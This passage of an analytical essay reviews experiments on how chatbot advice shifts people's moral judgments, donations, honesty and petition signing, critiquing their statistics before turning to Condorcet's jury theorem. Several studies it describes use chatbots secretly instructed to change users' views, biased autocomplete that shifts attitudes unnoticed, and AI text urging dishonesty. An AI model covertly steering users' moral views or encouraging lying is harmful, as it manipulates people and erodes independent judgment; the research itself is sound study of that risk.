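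Ikeda asked his Japanese participants nearly the same question, what they would have chosen without the advice, and counted any difference from their actual choice as a real change of mind. Krügel and colleagues regard this kind of answer as unreliable. Ikeda's method also casts some doubt on his finding that people who struggle with decisions are more easily influenced. His questionnaire measures, among other things, a habit of reconsidering decisions afterward, and people with that habit might be quicker to say that they could have chosen differently.

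Whether people were unaware of the advice's influence or merely unwilling to report it matters less for the argument about shared errors than for the remedy. People gave their verdicts after reading the advice, so anyone who noticed its influence and wanted to discount it could have done so, and the advice effect is what remained after any discounting. The remedy depends more on awareness because a warning can only help people who would use it.

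### Warnings about biased writing assistants

Researchers have tried warnings with a different kind of AI influence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions while an AI suggested slanted ways to complete their sentences. The questions included whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterward, participants' attitudes had moved toward the AI's position. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), reports that most participants were unaware of the bias.

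The team also warned some people beforehand and debriefed others afterward, but neither reduced the shift. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because both methods can protect people against misinformation.

One possible reason is that people can know about an influence without knowing how large it is. To correct a verdict, they need some idea of what it would have been without the influence, and a general warning doesn't tell them that. But a writing assistant differs from a chatbot that gives advice. People who accept a writing assistant's suggestions work them into their own sentences, a phrase at a time, and may persuade themselves as they write. A chatbot's advice is clearly not the user's own opinion, so it is easier to argue with. The result makes it doubtful that a warning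 would be enough for moral advice, but doesn't show that it would fail.

### Advice with the argument removed

A natural explanation for chatbots' influence is that they argue well. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this with the bridge dilemma. They took two of ChatGPT's answers from the earlier experiment, one for pushing and one against. Each contained a sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. Some participants read the whole answer, and others read it with the argument cut out. These are the shares who endorsed pushing:

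| Text credited to | Argument | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Advice effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Included | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | Removed | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| A moral advisor | Included | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| A moral advisor | Removed | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Removing the argument did not weaken the advice. With ChatGPT named as the source, the effect was 11 points larger when the advice came without an argument. Given the group sizes, the margin of error for that difference is about 13 points, so it could be due to chance, but the arguments are unlikely to have added more than two or three points. All 1,269 people in the analysis had correctly identified their advisor and the advice at the end of the survey. The percentages may therefore be inflated as in the first experiment, though this should affect advice with and without an argument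 about equally.

Reasons may still have played a part. Anyone who has just read the bridge dilemma knows that five deaths are worse than one and that pushing a man to his death is terrible, so ChatGPT's argument mostly repeated what readers already had in mind. A recommendation to push, even without an argument, may lead a reader to think of the case for pushing and find it convincing. Reasons would then have persuaded her, but she would have thought of them herself rather than getting them from the chatbot.

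Krügel and colleagues instead suggest that people follow advice because it offers an easy way out of a distressing choice between two bad options, and then find justifications for following it. As evidence, they report that among people who followed advice that came with an argument, those who believed it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible (4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6) than those who believed the same text came from a moral advisor (3.79). The first group also credited ChatGPT with less moral authority, so the researchers suggest that they compensated by persuading themselves that the advice made sense.

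The difference could also arise from who chose to follow the advice, because the comparison covers only those people. People who doubt that a chatbot has moral authority may follow it only if they find the text convincing, while people who respect a moral advisor may follow the advice anyway. Those who followed ChatGPT would then give higher plausibility ratings without rationalizing. Krügel and colleagues argue that greater plausibility could explain why people followed ChatGPT only if random assignment had failed. But this sorting happens after assignment, when people decide whether to follow the advice. Among all participants who read an argument, whether or not they followed it, the gap in plausibility was only about 0.2 points. Rationalization would also produce a larger gap among followers, so the ratings fit both accounts. The published abstract of *Justification optional* is more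 cautious than the preprint, saying only that advice "might" offer an easy way to escape.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd ones

In their third experiment, with 663 people, Landes and colleagues tested whether people defer to AI advice or are persuaded by the reasons it gives. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option in an everyday dilemma, such as the one about the uncle's laptop. Some participants read sensible reasons for the recommendation. Others read the recommendation without reasons, padded to the same length with a neutral summary of the dilemma. The rest read absurd reasons, including that laptops might become sentient and resent a low price, and that "mythical fortune-telling squirrels" favored the higher price.

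The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points toward the selfish end of the 100-point slider. Sensible reasons moved them about 10 points, which was not significantly more. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points in the opposite direction, which the researchers had not predicted. They conclude that people defer to a recommendation unless something about it looks wrong, a rule of thumb they call "seems good enough."

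The claim that good reasons add nothing is less secure than the claim that absurd reasons do harm. The reported statistics are consistent with sensible reasons adding as much as 7 points, which would double the influence of a bare recommendation. Also, the filler text in the bare version mentioned that the uncle had offered $200 and that the laptop might sell for $300 online. The extra $100 is the main reason to break the promise, so even readers who were given no argument had seen that reason.

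Participants' accounts of how they were influenced did not match the shifts in their answers. Those who read sensible reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers shifted about as much as those of people who read none. Participants in all three groups were equally inclined to say they would have answered the same way regardless of AdviceAI. Many were surely right, since the average shifts were small, but the groups shifted in different directions, and these self-reports do not reflect that. Deference would roughly mean treating AdviceAI's recommendation as in itself a reason to change one's answer, and participants tended to deny that it was one.

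### An experiment in which reasons mattered

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons made a large difference. The researchers, from a laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, adapted a classic experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which a person hears a whole group give the same wrong answer before giving her own. They had 165 people judge 18 dilemmas like the trolley cases. One group did so on a video call with six other people, all secretly working for the researchers. Two groups heard a synthesized voice presented as an AI's, though a person was playing recordings. One of these groups heard only the voice's answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two about an ethical principle. A control group answered alone. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answer went against what most people consider right.

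People who heard the AI's reasons conformed 0.8 standard deviations more than people who heard only its answers, a large difference for this kind of study. They conformed about as much as the people on the video call, but with roughly 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between those two groups.

Participants don't seem to have agreed with the AI merely out of politeness. They gave their answers aloud and also wrote them on a private form. The written answer differed from the spoken one 56% of the time on the video call, compared with 2.6% of the time among people who heard the AI's reasons.

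Two problems limit how much we can conclude from the paper. Venerina and colleagues measure conformity by the distance between a participant's answers and a set of "predicted" ones, with a shorter distance meaning more conformity. But they say they derived the predicted answers from the control group, who heard no advice, and in that case a short distance would mean that people had resisted the advice. Presumably they used the opposite of the control group's answers, but they don't say so. They also don't report whether people who heard the AI's bare answers conformed more than the control group would have by chance, so we can't tell whether bare answers moved anyone.

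Interviews afterward suggest why reasons might have helped. Several people who heard only answers thought the AI was faulty, and one remarked that it "has not been fully trained yet." People who heard reasons were more likely to credit it with knowledge of ethics. One of them acknowledged "something of a hint" from the AI but still felt that "the authorship was mine." People can evidently notice that advice helped them and still regard the verdict as their own, so we couldn't tell from even an accurate answer about influence whether a person wants to correct for it.

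### When a recommendation needs support

These results fit together if reasons mainly remove doubts about advice. The AI in the Russian experiment gave twelve strange answers in a row, which looked like a malfunction when they came without an explanation. Krügel and colleagues showed each person a single piece of advice, about a dilemma in which either answer can be defended, so readers had no cause for suspicion and the advice needed no reasons. The suspicion in the Russian experiment probably came from the run of strange answers rather than just the strangeness of each one, because advice to push worked without reasons even though most people reject pushing.

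This would also explain why, in Landes and colleagues' second experiment, AdviceAI's useless answers did not weaken its later moral advice. That advice came with sensible reasons, which may have been enough to restore the chatbot's credibility. If so, a recommendation without reasons from the same chatbot should have persuaded hardly anyone. That would be easy to test, but until someone does, the explanation is a guess, because the Russian study also differed from theirs in other ways, such as presenting the AI as a fellow participant and not as an advisor.

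People seem to value reasons when they choose an advisor. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed each of them three AI advisors across eight everyday dilemmas. One advisor recommended the option that the person's values favored, but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another argued from the person's own values for the opposite option. The third shared the person's values and recommended the favored option. People most often wanted to ask the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite option, choosing it 40% of the time, so they apparently weren't just looking for confirmation. However, the researchers inferred the favored option from the questionnaire, and it may not always have been what the person would have chosen.

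People can find an advisor convincing without acting differently. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, AI advisors stated more facts than human ones and justified their recommendations more often. Participants advised by AI rated their advisors as more convincing, rational and trustworthy, but donated about as much as the other participants.

### What the AI label changes

Experiments sometimes find no significant difference between an AI's influence and a human's because of how the researchers tested for one. In the table above, advice with an argument had an effect of 43 points under ChatGPT's name and 57 under a moral advisor's. Krügel and colleagues compared the sources separately for each direction of advice and found no significant difference. Combined, the two differences make a gap of 14 points, slightly more than its margin of error of about 13. The first experiment found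 a similar gap of 17 points. Without an argument, the gap was only 5 points. The AI label probably weakens advice somewhat on the bridge dilemma.

In Landes and colleagues' first experiment, on everyday dilemmas, the label had no detectable effect, but this is weak evidence that it makes no difference. The margin of error for any difference between the sources was about 11 points, so the label could have removed more than half of the 13-point advice effect without the researchers detecting it. Wolff reports four more studies with no meaningful difference between AI and human advisors. The evidence as a whole supports the modest claim that the label leaves most of the influence in place.

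The University of Kent describes four studies with more than 2,600 participants in which people trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones. But in *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, people still moved toward an AI's advice despite their lower trust. Asking people whether they trust chatbots on moral questions is therefore a poor way to estimate how much chatbots influence them.

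*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) seems at first to contradict the label experiments. Participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by humans and some by language models. They guessed who had written each one and said whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were better than chance but right less than 75% of the time. They were less likely to agree with judgments they believed came from an AI, whoever had written them.

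Here, though, participants guessed the source from the text instead of being given a label, so their disagreement may have come first. A reader who finds a judgment cold may decide that a machine wrote it. The wording could also have affected both answers. Cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save" influenced people's guesses as well as their agreement, and people tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning. When researchers assign the label at random, both groups read the same text and neither problem arises, so random labels give better evidence of how knowing the source affects a verdict. Garcia and colleagues' experiment is informative about what people expect an AI to sound like.

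Their participants did not prefer human-written justifications overall, and they favored the AI-written ones in particularly difficult moral cases. In an earlier moral Turing test, described in PsyPost's *AI generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers study finds*, people rated AI answers as more virtuous and trustworthy than human ones before learning that an AI had written any of them. Once told, they identified the AI's answer about 80% of the time. People may be prejudiced against AI moral judgment and still like much of it when they read it.

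### Moral testimony

Philosophers have long asked whether it matters that people defer to human advisors, as long as the advice is good. They call telling someone that an act is right or wrong, and expecting to be believed, moral testimony. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why. Suppose a reliable friend tells a woman that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it on his word. She may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why if she can't explain it or work out what it implies about leather shoes. Hills thinks such understanding is a large part of what moral thinking is for. If the friend instead describes how the animals live and she sees for herself why eating meat is wrong, she has that understanding even though he helped her reach it.

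Sarah McGrath's *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) asks why it seems odd to defer on moral questions when nobody minds deferring to a weather forecaster. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know them better than others. Part of an answer, which McGrath has explored in later work, is that we can check a forecaster against the weather but can't similarly check a moral expert without relying on our own moral judgment. This makes the AdviceAI result more troubling, because participants did have a record by which to judge the chatbot. The record was ridiculous, and it changed their ratings of the chatbot but didn't reduce its influence.

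Paulina Sliwa defends moral deference in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012). People ask their friends for moral advice all the time, and often they should. A father who knows he favors his younger son may do better to accept his sister's view of the boys' quarrel than to trust his own, because he can't remove his bias by thinking harder. The same defense could cover a person who consults a chatbot, if she has grounds for thinking it judges moral questions well. The people in the experiments had no such grounds, but many followed the advice.

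Hills and Sliwa disagree about how much is lost when someone reaches the right verdict by taking another person's word for it. Neither position gives reason to think that a person persuaded by good reasons they understand has become less independent in the personal sense.

None of the experiments tested understanding, so they don't show how many people were in this position. Based on Hills's account, researchers could test it by taking the advice away, asking people to explain their verdicts, and then giving them a related case in which the same reasons favor the opposite answer. People who had understood the reasons would change their verdicts, while people who had merely deferred would tend to give the same ones as before.

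Even if everyone passed that test, their errors could still be correlated. Two strangers in the same situation might ask a chatbot whether to move a confused father into a care home against his will. Suppose both mention a promise the family once made to him, and that this promise should decide the matter. The chatbot explains the danger of leaving him alone and the strain on the family, but omits the promise. Both readers understand the reasons given and rightly find them weighty, yet both could make the same mistake because the promise was left out. Religious perspectives, which models tend to leave out, could be missing in the same way.

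Say that the chatbot gives both readers the same reply and mentions the promise four times in five. When it does, both reach the right verdict. When it doesn't, each has an even chance of thinking of the promise unaided. Then

$$P(\text{one reader is wrong}) = 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$$

$$P(\text{both are wrong}) = 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.05$$

If the two readers' errors were independent, both would be wrong 1% of the time ($0.10 \times 0.10$). If both copied a chatbot that goes wrong whenever it leaves out the promise, both would be wrong 20% of the time. Thinking the reasons through prevents most of the shared mistakes that copying would cause, but both readers are still wrong five times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. They can't find these mistakes by checking the reasons in the reply, because all of those reasons are good.

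## Whether the shift lasts and changes what people do

Premise 4 says that the shift in people's verdicts lasts or affects what they do. Most of the experiments so far can't test either claim, because they asked for a verdict within minutes of the advice and then ended. One of the readers in the care home example might accept the chatbot's view on Monday but return to her earlier view by the time her family meets on Saturday. Or she might still hold the new view but leave her father where he is, because moving him is hard and her brother objects.

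Psychologists call it *compliance* when someone goes along with a source in the moment but privately keeps their own view. A change of view is lasting if the person would still report the new view weeks later, with the source gone. What a person does, such as signing a petition or telling a lie, can change without any change of view. For example, a fundraiser can get a donation from someone who already approved of the charity.

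### Two chatbots with opposite principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Pengzhao Lyu and colleagues tested whether chatbots can cause a lasting change in moral judgment. They set up one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontological principles and another to argue from utilitarian ones. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and gave a verdict after each discussion. Each person had about 49 exchanges with the chatbot, or two or three per dilemma. Two weeks after that, everyone judged the same dilemmas again without a chatbot.

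The researchers wanted to know which inclination had changed, but a count of verdicts can't show this. Someone who approves of killing one person to save several may care a great deal about the total outcome, or may just not mind killing very much. To tell these apart, the researchers used *process dissociation*, a method that psychologists first developed for memory research, as *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* explains. It adds cases where both inclinations favor the same answer.

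*Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* gives an example in which townspeople are hiding from soldiers and a baby is about to cry and give them away. In the conflict version, the soldiers will murder the townspeople, so smothering the baby saves lives but breaks a rule against killing. In the agreement version, the soldiers will only force the townspeople to do hard labor, so outcomes and rules both favor letting the baby live. Lyu and colleagues used ten dilemmas of each kind.

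The method assumes that the outcome decides a person's answer with probability $U$. When it doesn't, an aversion to causing harm leads her to reject the act with probability $D$, and otherwise she accepts it. Then

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{agreement}) = U + (1-U)D$$

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{conflict}) = (1-U)D$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $U$, and dividing the second line by $1-U$ gives $D$.

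Say that Ana and Ben both reject the harmful act in six of the ten conflict cases. Ana also rejects it in all ten agreement cases, so her $U$ is $1.0-0.6=0.4$ and her $D$ is $0.6/0.6=1$. Ben rejects it in only six agreement cases, so his $U$ is 0 and his $D$ is 0.6. Ana accepts harm only when it does more good than it costs, while Ben accepts it just as often when it doesn't. Their verdicts on the conflict cases alone would have made them look equally utilitarian. (The method fails for someone whose answers always follow the outcome, because $D$ is then zero divided by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five such people across their two studies.)

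The names of the two inclinations imply more than the method shows. *Social class and moral judgment* suggests calling them tendencies toward outcome maximization and harm rejection, because people's answers can fit a moral principle they don't hold.

### What remained after two weeks

These are the average scores in the first study. Lyu and colleagues appear to have standardized them, so that 0 is about average and 1 is about one standard deviation above it:

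| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the inclination it argued for by more than 0.8 standard deviations and had no significant effect on the other inclination. We can roughly translate this into verdicts using figures from *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, where $U$ averaged 0.19 and $D$ averaged 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.27 for $D$. If Lyu and colleagues' participants were similar, the deontological chatbot raised $D$ to about 0.69, and a typical person would have rejected the harm in five or six of the ten conflict cases instead of about four.

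Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this "only slight decay," which seems generous, since the differences shrank by about two-fifths and a quarter. The decay looks smaller within each group, but the comparison between groups is safer. Nobody in this study judged the dilemmas three times without a chatbot, so practice or boredom might have changed everyone's scores, and comparing the groups removes any change they share.

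The researchers also conclude that utilitarian influence lasts better than deontological influence, because only the deontological score fell significantly between the second and third sessions. But the deontological score fell by 0.23 and the utilitarian score by 0.16, and a difference of 0.07 between two groups of about 60 people is far too small to support that conclusion.

A more serious problem is that the final test reused the dilemmas participants had discussed. They had given a verdict on each one after the discussion, and some may have remembered and repeated it. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this, and they take the lasting shift as evidence that people had internalized the chatbot's arguments. The result does count against mere compliance, because there was no longer a chatbot to go along with. But someone who remembered deciding that it was wrong to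 smother the baby could give the same answer again without having become more deontological.

The researchers could have tested whether the inclination itself had changed by having people discuss half of the dilemmas and later testing them on the other half. Outside experiments, the same moral question rarely comes back in the same form. Chatbots will therefore have a much smaller effect on a society's moral opinions if they change only people's answers to questions those people have already asked than if they change how people approach new ones.

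Some participants also dropped out, with 34 of the 160 who started missing at least one session. If people who disliked arguing with their chatbot were more likely to drop out, those who remained would look more persuaded than the whole group was.

### From dilemmas to policies

Lyu and colleagues did include new questions in their second study. They assigned 274 Americans to discuss the dilemmas with one of the two chatbots or to judge them alone. Everyone then rated 11 imaginary policy proposals that the chatbots had not mentioned, on subjects such as abortion, gun ownership and compulsory organ donation, and said how likely they were to vote for each.

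The chatbots again shifted people's inclinations, this time compared with a group that had used no chatbot. The deontological chatbot raised deontological inclination by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered utilitarian inclination by about as much, a drop that was not clear in the first study. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67 standard deviations and left deontological inclination about the same.

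For the policies, the researchers report *indirect effects*, which estimate how much a chatbot changed people's policy views by changing their inclinations. On abortion, the deontological chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.63 units compared with the group that used no chatbot. The reported result implies that people who scored one unit higher rated a policy of free choice on abortion about 0.83 points lower on a seven-point scale. The indirect effect is the product of these two numbers, −0.52 points.

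The chatbots were assigned at random, so the 0.63 is a causal effect, but the 0.83 is only a correlation. A religious upbringing may lead someone both to reject harm in the dilemmas and to oppose abortion. A chatbot could then raise that person's dilemma score without changing their mind about abortion. Comparing the three groups' policy ratings directly would avoid this problem, but Lyu and colleagues base their conclusion on the indirect estimates.

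By those estimates, the deontological chatbot made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies and less inclined to agree with ten of them. The effects on agreement were mostly between a fifth and half of a point, and some were barely distinguishable from zero. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any policy. The researchers had predicted this difference, reasoning that people who judge by outcomes will still disagree about what a policy's outcomes would be, while people wary of doing harm will tend not to endorse anything new. Consistent with this explanation, support fell for abortion rights, legal euthanasia, military conscription and the torture of terrorists, which have little in common except that each was a proposed change.

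The second study offers some evidence that the influence spreads to new questions, but not that the spread lasts, because participants rated the policies right after the discussions.

### Ratings pushed toward the middle

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight cases of everyday wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 ("not immoral at all") to 9 ("extremely immoral"). After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the case again. For four of the cases, the chatbot discussed the case and had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants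 rated all eight cases again.

If someone's first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for a more lenient view. If it was below 5, the chatbot argued for a stricter one. (A rating of exactly 5 left the direction to chance.) The average ratings moved as follows:

| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
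| Arguing for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral subject (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but their tests found no significant difference between the second and third ratings. They base the claim on standardized effect sizes, which the paper reports inconsistently. The largest at follow-up is 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the results, so the averages are a better guide.

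Because the chatbot always argues toward the middle, *regression to the mean* looks like persuasion. Suppose a student's settled view of the manager is a 6, but his rating varies from 4 to 8 with his mood. If he says 8 today, his next rating will probably be lower, and if he says 4, it will probably be higher, whether or not a chatbot argues with him. Either change would be in the same direction as the chatbot's arguments.

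The neutral conversations don't correct for chance changes in ratings in the main analysis. They followed a mix of high and low ratings, so chance falls and rises cancel out in the average. The researchers' overall measure of persuasion has the same flaw, because they counted any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive in the persuasion cases, but counted rises as positive and falls as negative in the neutral cases.

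Teng and colleagues recognized the danger and ran an additional check by splitting the neutral cases into those that people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below it. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes of conversation, while the persuasion ratings did, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the high neutral ratings fell significantly, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean, and the low ones drifted upward. Because the high persuasion ratings held steady over the same period, the researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted.

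I don't think that conclusion follows. High ratings in the neutral cases could stay at 7.5 after the conversation and drift down to 6.8 within two weeks, while those in the persuasion cases fall from 7.5 to 7.0 at once and then also reach 6.8. The neutral ratings would then fall much further between the second and third sessions, which is the pattern that Teng and colleagues report. But both would end at the same rating, and the chatbot would only have sped up a change that was coming anyway. Their check compares only the second and third ratings. To show a lasting effect, they would need to compare the total change from the first rating to the third in cases that started equally high.

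The paper's evidence that people were unaware of the influence is also weak. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing, and the researchers infer that they hadn't noticed any attempt at persuasion. But people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still find it convincing. It is also unclear what "convincing" meant to people who had just been chatting about dogs and cats. A direct question, such as whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds, would have been more informative.

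Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. The persuasive chatbot had a modest overall effect on these ratings immediately afterward, but not two weeks later. When it had argued for leniency, people judged the act less wrong but didn't significantly reduce the punishment. The researchers point out that they had told the chatbot to target judgments of immorality, not punishment. Still, a judgment about punishment is closer to conduct than a rating of wrongness is, and the chatbot influenced it less.

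### A donation that did not follow the advice

In Maier and colleagues' experiment, 423 participants made a decision that could cost them money. They entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some received no advice. The other 149 participants served as advisors.

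People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the results don't rule out an effect of ChatGPT on donations. The margin of error on the difference between ChatGPT and no advice is nearly £6, so the chatbot could have lowered the average donation by as much as £10 or raised it by about £1. The researchers' Bayesian analysis also gave only weak evidence of no difference, finding the data 2.4 times as likely if there was none as under a standard assumption about how large a difference might be.

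The averages also don't show how many people changed their minds. If a chatbot persuades one person to give £20 more and another to give £20 less, the average stays the same. Before the conversation, Maier and colleagues recorded how much each of the 294 people who received advice intended to donate. These intentions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in final donations. Most people seem to have stayed fairly close to their original plan, and only five changed their donation by more than £50.

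The people who received advice stated a plan first, which may itself have made them more reluctant to change it. Those who received no advice decided without stating a plan, so the groups differed in more than whether they had an advisor.

### Advice that people say they followed

A much larger experiment seems to show that people do act on a chatbot's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their own health, career or relationships, and 75.6% of them said two to three weeks later that they had followed the chatbot's advice.

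In the comparison group, which had talked with the AI about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice. Some of the advice may have been easy to follow, like trying a new recipe, and some people may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports, which may be inaccurate or flattering.

The 16-point difference between the groups doesn't measure how much the advice changed conduct. Someone who already meant to apologize to her sister could truthfully say she followed a chatbot's advice to apologize. To find out what the advice caused, researchers would have to give people with similar problems different advice and then check what they did. Luettgau and colleagues did vary whether the chatbot had personal information about the user, and having it slightly raised the share of people who said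 they followed the advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Other results suggest that people weren't just reporting trivial steps they would have taken anyway. They were more likely to report following advice that had surprised them, and at least 60% reported following advice even when it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Religious believers were more likely than others to say they had followed the advice, and Zheng and colleagues found that they also seek moral advice from chatbots more often. But these are correlations, and the topics were mostly practical. The experiment makes it plausible that people act on a chatbot's moral advice, but it didn't test whether they do.

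### Advice and dishonesty

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) compared how people behaved after opposite kinds of advice. The 1,817 participants each rolled a die in private and reported the result. A reported 1 was worth 50p and a reported 6 was worth £3, although only a tenth of participants, chosen at random, were paid. Nobody could check an individual's roll, but honest reports would average 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people lied.

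Before reporting, some participants read a short text encouraging honesty or dishonesty. Either another person or GPT-J, an early open-source language model, had written it. These are the average reports from people who knew only that the author might have been either:

| Advice | Written by AI | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging dishonesty | 4.59 | 4.58 |
| Encouraging honesty | 4.00 | 3.92 |

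People who read no advice reported an average of 3.98, so they were already exaggerating by about half a point. AI advice to be dishonest more than doubled the exaggeration, and the share of people reporting a 6 rose from 21% to 32%. Advice to be honest made no detectable difference. Telling people whether an AI or a person had written the advice didn't change how they responded to it. Labels also made little difference in most of the experiments on verdicts.

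The advice to lie and the money both encouraged participants to exaggerate. Leib and colleagues suggest that the advice gave people an excuse for something they were already tempted to do. Participants who had read it rated exaggerating as more justifiable than those who had read advice to be honest (41 versus 28 on a scale from 0 to 100). They gave these ratings after reporting their roll, so some may have been justifying a lie they had just told. The finding is still relevant to advice about everyday conflicts, because a person who asks a chatbot whether he can back out of a promise often wants to, and a yes may affect him more than a no.

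### Why the donation result was different

Two other experiments found that chatbots could persuade people to give money away, which is evidence against explaining the donation result by saying that people listen to a chatbot only until their own money is involved. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. The dice experiment is only weak evidence against this explanation, since lying earned people money.

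In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In two studies totaling 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject. In the first study, the conversation also led people to give an extra 4.9% of a small cash bonus to the organization behind the petition.

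An equivalent increase in Maier and colleagues' experiment would have been nearly £5 of the £97. An increase that large is unlikely, because their results are consistent with one of about £1 at most. The donation experiment was small, but that alone doesn't explain why ChatGPT didn't have the effect that the petition chatbots had.

The instructions are a better explanation. The petition chatbots and those that raised money for Save the Children had instructions to persuade. Lyu and colleagues gave each chatbot a moral theory to argue from, Teng and colleagues gave theirs a direction to push in, and Leib and colleagues trained their model on texts written to encourage honesty or dishonesty. Maier and colleagues only described the decision to ChatGPT and asked it to stay on topic. It had no side to argue for, and when it suggested a sum, the amount was on average almost the same as human advisors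 suggested, so its advice was unlikely to shift people's decisions on average.

Another possibility is that chatbots change people's verdicts more easily than their actions. In the petition experiments, the versions of the chatbot that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that persuaded the most people to sign. Instructing the chatbot to provide information about the issue changed opinions especially well but produced no more signatures than other approaches. Opinions shifted mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already had. Chatbots seem to have gotten signatures mainly by prompting supporters to act, rather than by converting opponents.

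That is a good reason not to infer changes in conduct from changes in verdicts, but the evidence that the two are unrelated is limited. The correlations come from only 15 versions of the conversation in one study and eight in the other. In the second study, all eight versions raised signing by 16 to 24 points, which leaves little variation for detecting a correlation.

This distinction doesn't explain the donation result very well either. Maier and colleagues asked people how much they planned to give, not how much they thought they ought to give, so we don't know whether ChatGPT changed anyone's moral verdict without changing their planned donation, or changed neither.

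To tell these explanations apart, researchers could repeat the donation experiment with three versions of the same model: one with no instructions to persuade, one told to argue for giving and one told to argue for keeping the money. They would also ask participants, before and after, how much a person in their position ought to give. If donations changed only with the instructed versions, the worry about conduct would apply mainly to chatbots set up to push people in a particular direction. An ordinary chatbot could still push many people the same way if its training had given it a consistent leaning that it kept when users disagreed.

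## What a shared advisor does to the reliability of a majority

Premise 6 is that, without advice, people's mistakes would be independent enough to offset one another. Whether a chatbot that pushes many people the same way makes their combined judgment worse depends on this premise. The usual support for it is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

Condorcet imagined people voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each voter has the same reliability, meaning the probability of giving the right answer, and it is above one half. The voters' errors are independent. Condorcet concluded that the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, with its reliability approaching 100%.

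Take three people who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right 21.6% of the time ($0.6^3$), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time ($3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4$). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, which is already better than any one of them. For 101 people the same sum runs over every way that at least 51 of them can be right:

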